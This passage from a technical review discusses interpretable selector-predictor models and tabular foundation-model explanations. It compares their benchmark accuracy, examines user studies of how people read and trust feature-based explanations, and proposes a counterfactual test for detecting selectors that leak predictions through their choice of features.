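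Swamy and colleagues measured the accuracy of InterpretCC as a whole, which is what a school needs to know if it only wants good predictions. This accuracy doesn't establish that four or five features per student are enough for those predictions. Establishing that would take a test such as EVAL-X.

The poor result on breast cancer is mildly reassuring, because a model that had learned to encode the diagnosis well in the mask would not have fallen eleven points behind the black box.

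### Credit defaults and handwritten digits

Accuracy figures for the other selector–predictor methods are often reported without a black box for comparison. On the records of 30,000 credit card customers, Ellinson and colleagues also predicted the real outcome, whether a customer would default the next month. Over 20 runs, the average AUC was 0.770 for Hide&Seek, 0.771 for INVASE and 0.756 for REAL-X, with standard errors of 0.001 to 0.002. Hide&Seek and INVASE performed equally well, and REAL-X was slightly but clearly worse. Ellinson and colleagues give no result for a network that reads all 23 features, so these figures don't show how much selecting features reduced accuracy.

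They did use black boxes in an experiment on telling handwritten 3s from 8s. Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X all reached at least 99.1% accuracy, and so did an ordinary neural network and a large set of decision trees that they trained for LIME and SHAP to explain. The task is too easy to reveal much difference.

Selecting the right features doesn't guarantee good predictions. When Ellinson and colleagues used the Syn1 formula to generate artificial labels for the credit card customers, Hide&Seek and INVASE both picked almost exactly the right features. Hide&Seek still had a higher AUC (0.664 versus 0.601), and the gap must come mostly from how well the predictors used those features.

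### Earlier comparisons on tables and time series

Sparsity should help most on small datasets with many columns, and Yang and colleagues tested LSPIN on six of these in 2021. It was far more accurate than an ordinary neural network while using a small share of the columns. In most cases it also beat TabNet, REAL-X and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. A version with a linear predictor was even more accurate, which surprised Yang and colleagues. This makes sense if overfitting was the main problem, since a linear predictor is less able to memorise the data.

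Ismail and colleagues compared their mixture of simple models with deep networks on 15 tabular and time-series datasets. They found the mixture about as accurate as the deep networks overall and more accurate on most of the datasets.

Both results are now mainly of historical interest because black-box models have improved. The strongest models for small tables are now tabular foundation models, which are transformers pretrained on many datasets. Given a table of labelled rows and a new row, such a model predicts the new row's label in a single pass, without further training.

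### A linear model for each case

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use a foundation model to build a separate linear formula for each case. Their method, TICL³, relies on TabICLv2, one of the most accurate of these models, and works as follows:

1. The program divides the training rows into five parts. For each part, the foundation model reads the other four with their labels, then outputs class probabilities and a representation, a list of numbers describing each row. No row's own label influences its output.
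2. The program fits one linear model to these probabilities for the whole dataset. The fit uses an elastic net, a penalty that keeps coefficients small and sets some to exactly zero.
3. For a new case, the program finds the 400 training rows with the most similar representations. It weights each in proportion to exp(s/0.1), where s is the similarity, so a row with s = 0.9 counts 7.4 times as much as one with s = 0.7.
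4. It fits a second linear model to the errors that the shared model makes on those rows.
5. It adds the two models together. The sum gives a score for each class, which the program turns into probabilities by cutting off values outside the range from 0 to 1 and rescaling the rest to add up to 1.

The explanation lists each feature's contribution, which is its combined coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. Suppose quiz speed has a shared coefficient of −0.05 and a local correction of 0.20, and a student's quiz speed is two units above average. The combined coefficient is 0.15, so quiz speed adds 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 to the score for failing. If the baseline is 0.35 and all other features together contribute −0.05, the score is 0.60.

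The contributions and the baseline add up exactly to the score, but not always to the final probability, because of the clipping and rescaling.

Eisenberg and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the linear score can be from the foundation model's probability:

distance ≤ r × (1 + d/√0.0075).

Here r is the largest possible difference between the shared model's error on the new case and its error on a retrieved row, and d is the distance between the new case's features and the weighted average of its neighbours' features. If r is 0.05 and d is 1, the limit is 0.63. That is too loose to guarantee much about a probability, so the measured accuracy is better evidence.

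### Accuracy against current models

Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL³ on 386 datasets from four collections, counting a dataset once for each collection it appears in. The table gives average accuracy in percent. MAPLE is an older method that also fits a linear model for each case, the explainable boosting machine adds up one curve per feature, and CatBoost combines decision trees.

| | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
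|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TabPFNv2, another foundation model | 86.5 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| MAPLE | 83.0 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 82.0 |
| Neural additive model | 82.7 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

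TICL³ was 0.3 to 1.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2, with an average gap of 1.1 points over the 386 datasets. It beat CatBoost on 266 of them. Replacing the foundation model's output with a linear formula therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. This evidence is much stronger than InterpretCC's because it covers so many datasets and compares TICL³ with a current black-box model.

The margin over CatBoost is less certain. Eisenberg and colleagues limited every training set to 1,600 rows and didn't tune any method to the benchmarks. Tree methods might catch up with more data or better settings.

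On 119 datasets with numerical targets, TICL³'s error relative to the spread of the true values was 0.515, between TabICLv2's 0.479 and CatBoost's 0.537. Its error was about 7% higher than that of TabICLv2, the foundation model, which is a larger gap than in the previous comparison.

In the timed comparison on CC-18, predicting a test set took 6.8 seconds with TICL³ and 0.7 seconds with a single copy of TabICLv2. With a shorter fitting procedure and 30 neighbours instead of 400, TICL³ took 1.5 seconds and its accuracy rose by half a point.

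### What the linear formula leaves out

The foundation model reads every feature when it chooses the neighbours, and those neighbours affect the coefficients. As Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge, a feature with a coefficient of zero may therefore still have influenced the prediction. The listed contributions don't show this influence, much as a mask doesn't show why the selector chose it.

Their other experiments suggest this influence is large. On ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was 76.1% accurate, and adding the local correction raised accuracy to 89.9%. The local model alone reached 90.2%, but in 32% of cases its explanation was empty because every contribution was zero. In those cases, the prediction came entirely from the constant term, which depends on the foundation model's outputs for the neighbours.

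A faster variant fits up to 64 local models in advance and blends the eight closest to each new case. Its accuracy was within 0.3 points of the main version's on all four collections, but its explanation was empty for 44% of the real cases that Eisenberg and colleagues examined. The main version's explanations were never empty in these tests. But its baseline also changes from case to case, so part of the difference between two people's predictions may come from the baseline instead of the listed contributions.

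### Finding the true features

Eisenberg and colleagues tested whether the coefficients identify the right features, using the formulas of Syn4 to Syn6 with 1,800 training cases. A fourth task had two groups of cases, each with its own pair of relevant features, plus 46 irrelevant features. They told every method how many features to pick. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, and its last row gives the average score of a random pick.

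| | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICL³ | 51.2 | 54.0 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| MAPLE | 40.8 | 48.0 | 45.5 | 62.4 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 43.9 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| LIME, applied to TabICLv2 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 96.4 |
| SHAP, applied to TabICLv2 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 68.9 | 55.6 |
| Random pick | 36.4 | 36.4 | 45.5 | 4.0 |

TICL³ had the highest average among the interpretable models, at 53.9 against MAPLE's 49.2, with practically the same prediction accuracy. But it got only about half the features right, and on Syn6 it was ten points better than chance. LIME and SHAP found more of the true features by explaining the foundation model from outside. Eisenberg and colleagues don't consider these two methods direct competitors, because LIME and SHAP scores don't determine any prediction.

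This test excluded LSPIN and the other selector–predictor methods, although its tasks were adapted from the LSPIN paper. Hide&Seek did far better on the same three formulas without being given the number of features to pick, but it was trained on 10,000 cases.

Linear formulas are poorly suited to these tasks. In Syn4, the effect of a small change in X1 is proportional to X2, so if X2 is close to zero, X1 gets a small coefficient even though it belongs on the list. The switch feature X11 can also get a coefficient close to zero. This can happen when the foundation model retrieves only neighbours with the same sign of X11. The same rule then applies to all of them, so X11 doesn't help to predict the differences between them, even though it determined which neighbours the model retrieved.

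## What user studies show

To find out whether explanations help people, researchers have measured which explanations people prefer, how well people can predict a model's output, and how well they do a task with the model's help. These measures can disagree, and a selector that leaks the prediction through its choice of features can do well on some of them.

### Teachers rate four kinds of explanation

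Swamy and colleagues measured the preferences of 56 teachers, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and about half had taken or helped to create an online course. The teachers imagined being assistants on the signal processing course and read about four randomly chosen students, three of whom had failed. For each student, they received predictions from four different models, each with a short text and a graph. They rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, for a total of 80 ratings per teacher. They also ranked the criteria by importance, and the last column of the table gives the resulting weights.

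| | Feature gating | Group routing | Self-explaining network | Neural additive model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for understanding the prediction | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 3.25 | 0.28 |
| Helps to judge whether to trust the model | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 | 0.23 |
| Helps to give the student feedback | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.08 | 0.21 |
| Complete | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.76 | 3.18 | 0.16 |
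| Concise | 3.68 | 3.72 | 2.82 | 3.13 | 0.12 |
| Overall | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.20 | |

Feature gating had the highest overall score. The self-explaining network scored highest on completeness and lowest on conciseness, probably because its graph showed all 180 weekly values for each of five concepts. Group routing scored only 0.03 points higher than the self-explaining network overall, and lower on trust and completeness. The study therefore supports feature gating more than InterpretCC as a whole.

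Swamy and colleagues report that feature gating was significantly better than both rival designs on every criterion except completeness. The published trust ratings are hard to reconcile with this claim. Feature gating led the self-explaining network by 0.14 points, with standard deviations of about 0.9 and at most 224 ratings per design. With the test they used, a gap would normally have to be about 0.23 points to be significant.

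Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the presentation may have influenced the ratings. They revised the materials over four rounds of pilots with eight people, and they note that the wording did not always favour their own design, since the self-explaining network was rated more complete. But the graphs also differed in what they showed. For feature gating, they plotted the student's own behaviour over four weeks, under headings such as quiz speed. For the additive model, they plotted the importance of 15 weekly values, and for the self-explaining network, the importance of values within groups called "Concept 3" or "Concept 5". A teacher can give feedback on a graph of a student's behaviour much more easily than on a graph of importance scores. Some of feature gating's lead may therefore come from the choice of graph, since the study could have plotted the additive model's most important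 features in the same way.

The study also covered only one course, one profession and four students. Ratings of completeness depended on the combination of design and student, so the designs might have ranked differently with four other students. Swamy and colleagues kept the number of students small because people lost concentration in longer versions, and they say that general conclusions would require many more tasks and fields.

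### Radiologists rank parts of X-rays

Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to compare the image patches that REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and BASE-X selected from 50 chest X-rays, some showing an enlarged heart. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw the four selections in random order and ranked them by whether the visible patches gave enough information for a diagnosis. Ties were allowed.

| | Average rank (1 is best) | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
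|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 1.08 | highest of the four |
| BASE-X | 2.29 | 51.7% |
| INVASE | 2.85 | 52.3% |
| L2X | 3.57 | 54.0% |

The radiologists ranked REAL-X first almost every time. Its patches followed the edges of the heart, which doctors measure to make this diagnosis, while the other methods often left those areas out. REAL-X also ranked first on the automatic test, EVAL-X. The two rankings differed on the order of the other three methods, but with 300 test images, differences of one or two points under EVAL-X could easily be due to chance.

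Ranking first means only that a method's patches were better than the alternatives, not that they were sufficient. The comparison also didn't control how much of the image each method showed. L2X had a limit of ten patches, while a penalty determined the number for the other methods, and a method that shows more of the heart has an advantage. The radiologists didn't make a diagnosis from the patches, which would have tested their judgement directly.

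### Guessing a review's verdict from a few words

Chen and colleagues tested L2X by asking crowd workers to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative from selected words alone. L2X selected the words to explain a network that classified the reviews with 90% accuracy. Workers saw ten words from each review, and the reviews averaged 231 words. Across 500 reviews, the workers' combined judgement matched the network's label 84.4% of the time. In a second test with a different network, workers saw one selected sentence per review and matched the network's label 77.4% of the time.

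Chen and colleagues compare the 84.4% with 83.3% for people who read whole reviews. However, they left out reviews that workers called neutral, either because the ten words expressed no opinion or because positive and negative words balanced out, and they don't report how many there were. If one in ten reviews was left out, the workers matched the network on only 76% of all reviews.

The workers also judged the reviewer's opinion rather than predicting the network's output. Because the network was usually right, workers who recognised that opinion would usually match the network's label. A selector could take advantage of this by classifying the review first and then choosing words that fit that classification. The hypothetical model of Zheng and colleagues does this, and it would score very well even though the selected words played no part in its classification.

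In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a similar task to test an assumption that designers of selectors usually make, that shorter rationales are easier to understand. They built a model called LimitedInk that selects any given share of a text. For each of 100 film reviews that it had classified correctly, they prepared rationales containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the words, along with random selections of the same lengths. They replaced hidden passages with dots of random length to conceal the review's length, and made sure that no worker saw the same review twice. The 110 participants completed 1,169 sets of five reviews.

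With 10% of the text, people identified the right label 61% of the time from LimitedInk's words and 63% of the time from random words. Longer rationales did better. These are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over positive and negative reviews:

| Share of the text shown | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimitedInk | 70.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Random words | 67.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 |

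The benefit levelled off at about 40% of the text, while most earlier models selected between 10% and 30% of these reviews. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between LimitedInk and random words, but their test compares the average answer, positive or negative, instead of the share of correct answers. At 10%, it therefore shows only that the selected words had no visible advantage, not that random words were better. They acknowledge that the study covered one dataset and one model.

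The result for the shortest rationales may also be a sign of leakage. LimitedInk trains its selector and predictor together, so the predictor may have learned to use words that are of little help to a human reader. But networks can also learn real patterns that people miss, so the gap between people and the model doesn't prove leakage.

Workers who saw the words L2X selected, about 4% of the text, did much better than workers who saw the 10% LimitedInk selected. But the studies scored answers differently. In the L2X study, Chen and colleagues combined several people's answers and dropped the neutral ones, while in the LimitedInk study, Shen and colleagues made every worker choose a label. Comparing the two results therefore reveals little about which model selects better words.

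### Predicting what the model will do

A stricter test is whether people can predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, the explanation and the output, and predict how the model would respond to a changed input.

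Ismail and colleagues used the counterfactual version to test their mixture of simple models. Fifteen participants received data about a shop and an explanation of a sales forecast, then predicted whether a given change would raise the forecast, lower it or leave it the same. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Over 77 cases, participants were right 69% of the time with the mixture's explanations and 42% of the time with SHAP explanations of an ordinary neural network.

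This comparison changes both the model and the explanation. A linear formula is easier to predict than a neural network, however well someone explains the network. The task also suited the mixture, because a coefficient directly shows the effect of a change and a SHAP value does not. The mixture was also much less accurate, with a typical error on daily sales of 1,299 with linear experts and 821 with small decision trees, compared with 458 for the neural network.

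Participants also chose which explanation they trusted more. They picked the mixture's in 87% of cases (67) and SHAP's in 6.5%, but they predicted the mixture's behaviour correctly in only 53 cases.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied faithfulness directly. They simulated an AI that sorted time series into two classes, so they knew which stretch of each series determined the answer. Their 200 participants saw each series with a highlighted stretch that overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. The shapes had no everyday meaning, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants practised predicting the AI's answer on 20 series, seeing it after each guess, and then predicted it for 20 more without feedback.

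Participants predicted the AI's output less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was 100% correct, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly correct highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A faithful explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that people understand the model, even if they predict its output correctly. The highlighting imitated post-hoc explanations, but it looks much like a selector's mask, so people probably have similar problems when shown selected features.

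Forward simulation works best when the test includes some of the model's mistakes. Otherwise, participants can succeed by solving the task themselves, as they could with LimitedInk's correctly classified reviews. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used a better design to test concept-based explanations. The researchers chose 20 texts from each of two datasets so that every model was right on 80% to 90% of them. Participants first classified the texts without an explanation, then predicted the model's output with one. The first round provides a baseline for measuring how much the explanation helped.

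### Success at a task

For many users, the most relevant measure of an explanation is whether it helps them do their own task, such as helping students, rather than predict a network's output. Neither the teacher study nor the radiologist study measured this. Swamy and colleagues did not follow any students whom teachers had advised, so they could not tell whether the highly rated explanations led to better advice.

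Baer and colleagues review experiments that did measure task success, though not with selector–predictor models. In one, deliberately wrong explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds with an AI's help, especially if they were not experts. In another, on architectural styles, wrong explanations also harmed people's performance after the AI's help had ended. These experiments compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, whereas an explanation that omits one switch feature is harder to recognise as wrong.

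Task success is also a weak test of faithfulness. Students might improve after advice about quizzes because the advice is good in general, even if the network didn't use quiz behavior. The advice might also fail to help when the explanation is faithful, because quiz speed could determine the prediction without causing failure.

### Misreading what an explanation leaves out

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied whether people notice what an explanation doesn't tell them. Their 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw explanations of a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. The model was either a logistic regression or a decision tree, and all the explanations were faithful. There were four types:

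- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall.
- **Decision surface:** a map of how the prediction changes when two features change and the others stay the same.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence stating a small change that would have led to a low-risk prediction.
- **Model architecture:** the formula or the tree itself.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to settle one statement but not the other. For instance, participants could not tell from the importance chart whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk, because the chart did not show the direction of each feature's effect.

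People understood the information shown in the explanations reasonably well. They were right 85% of the time for the decision surface, 68% for feature importance, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model architecture. They were much worse at recognising when information was missing. They did best with the counterfactual, but even then only 39% correctly answered that they could not infer the missing information, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing. With feature importance and model architecture, those who wrongly believed they could infer it were more confident than those who answered correctly.

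Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misread, but their evidence is mixed. The counterfactual explanation was hard to understand and led to the fewest misreadings, which supports their conclusion. However, the architecture explanation was also hard to understand, and people recognised its missing information about as rarely as they did for the two easy explanations. Each type of explanation also had its own questions, which may have differed in difficulty. It is safer to conclude that people often overlook missing information, whether or not they find an explanation easy to understand.

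This matters for selected features because a short list doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the probability, why the selector chose it, or whether a hidden feature influenced that choice. The wording in the teacher study encouraged people to get the last point wrong. Swamy and colleagues showed feature gating with text saying that the model had found two features most predictive and "only used these features to make the prediction". That is true of the predictor at most, but a teacher would naturally conclude that the student's other behaviour had no influence.

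### What a trust rating measures

Suppose two models both predict that a student will fail, and both list quiz speed and time on problems as the explanation. In the first model, these features determined the prediction. In the second, the selector predicted failure from the student's irregular attendance and passed that prediction on through its choice of these two features. A teacher sees the same text and graph from both models, so ratings of the explanation alone can't distinguish them, however many teachers take part.

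Participants in the teacher study had even less information, because Swamy and colleagues withheld the students' real results and the models' accuracy to avoid biasing the ratings. A high trust score therefore shows that the explanation made teachers feel they could judge the model. This is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, but it is still useful to designers because teachers may ignore a system whose explanations they find unhelpful.

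Ratings may also fail to reflect people's understanding. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people's ratings matched how well they predicted the AI only when the highlighting was fully correct. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that ratings are least informative when an explanation is flawed and a warning would be most useful.

A leaking selector may even have an advantage in a preference study. Leakage lets it keep fewer features without losing accuracy, so its explanations are more concise. If it omits only a switch feature, all the features it lists are relevant. If it selects features that support a prediction it has already made, its explanations will look more convincing than faithful ones, which may include evidence on both sides.

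The radiologists could reject L2X's patches because they knew where to look for an enlarged heart. Preference studies can expose a crude code if participants know which features should matter and the code uses others. Teachers have no such knowledge about 45 measures of clicking behaviour, so almost any two of them would seem a believable explanation for why a student failed.

### A study that would expose a leak

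Forward simulation would not reliably expose a leak either, because participants who practise with feedback, as in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, can learn the selector's code just as the predictor did. They might notice that students whose explanation names proactivity always fail, and then predict the model's output perfectly without looking at the values.

Counterfactual simulation can expose it, provided that the researchers change only features that the explanation leaves out. The study could work like this:

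1. Participants see a case, the selected features and the prediction.
2. The researchers change some hidden features, and participants say whether the prediction will change or whether they can't tell.
3. The program runs the selector and the predictor on the altered case and compares the new prediction with the answers.

In the earlier Syn4 example, a leaking selector lists only X1 and X2. If the researchers raise X11 above zero and increase X3, participants who believe the list will expect the prediction to stay the same, but the selector switches to X3 through X6 and the prediction reverses.

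A selector that meets the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues would pass this test, because changes to hidden values can't affect its mask. If the selector draws its masks at random, the program would have to compare averages over many draws.

Most small changes to the input won't alter the mask, so the researchers should first search for ones that do, using realistic values such as those of another student. They should also include changes that don't affect the prediction, or participants will learn to answer "it will change" every time.

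A computer can find these reversals without participants, but participants are needed to measure how many people the explanation misleads. Researchers could also test whether better wording helps by telling one group that the model "only used these features" and another that it read everything before choosing them. If the second group more often answered that they couldn't tell, the second wording would have prevented some of the misreading, even though the model still leaked.
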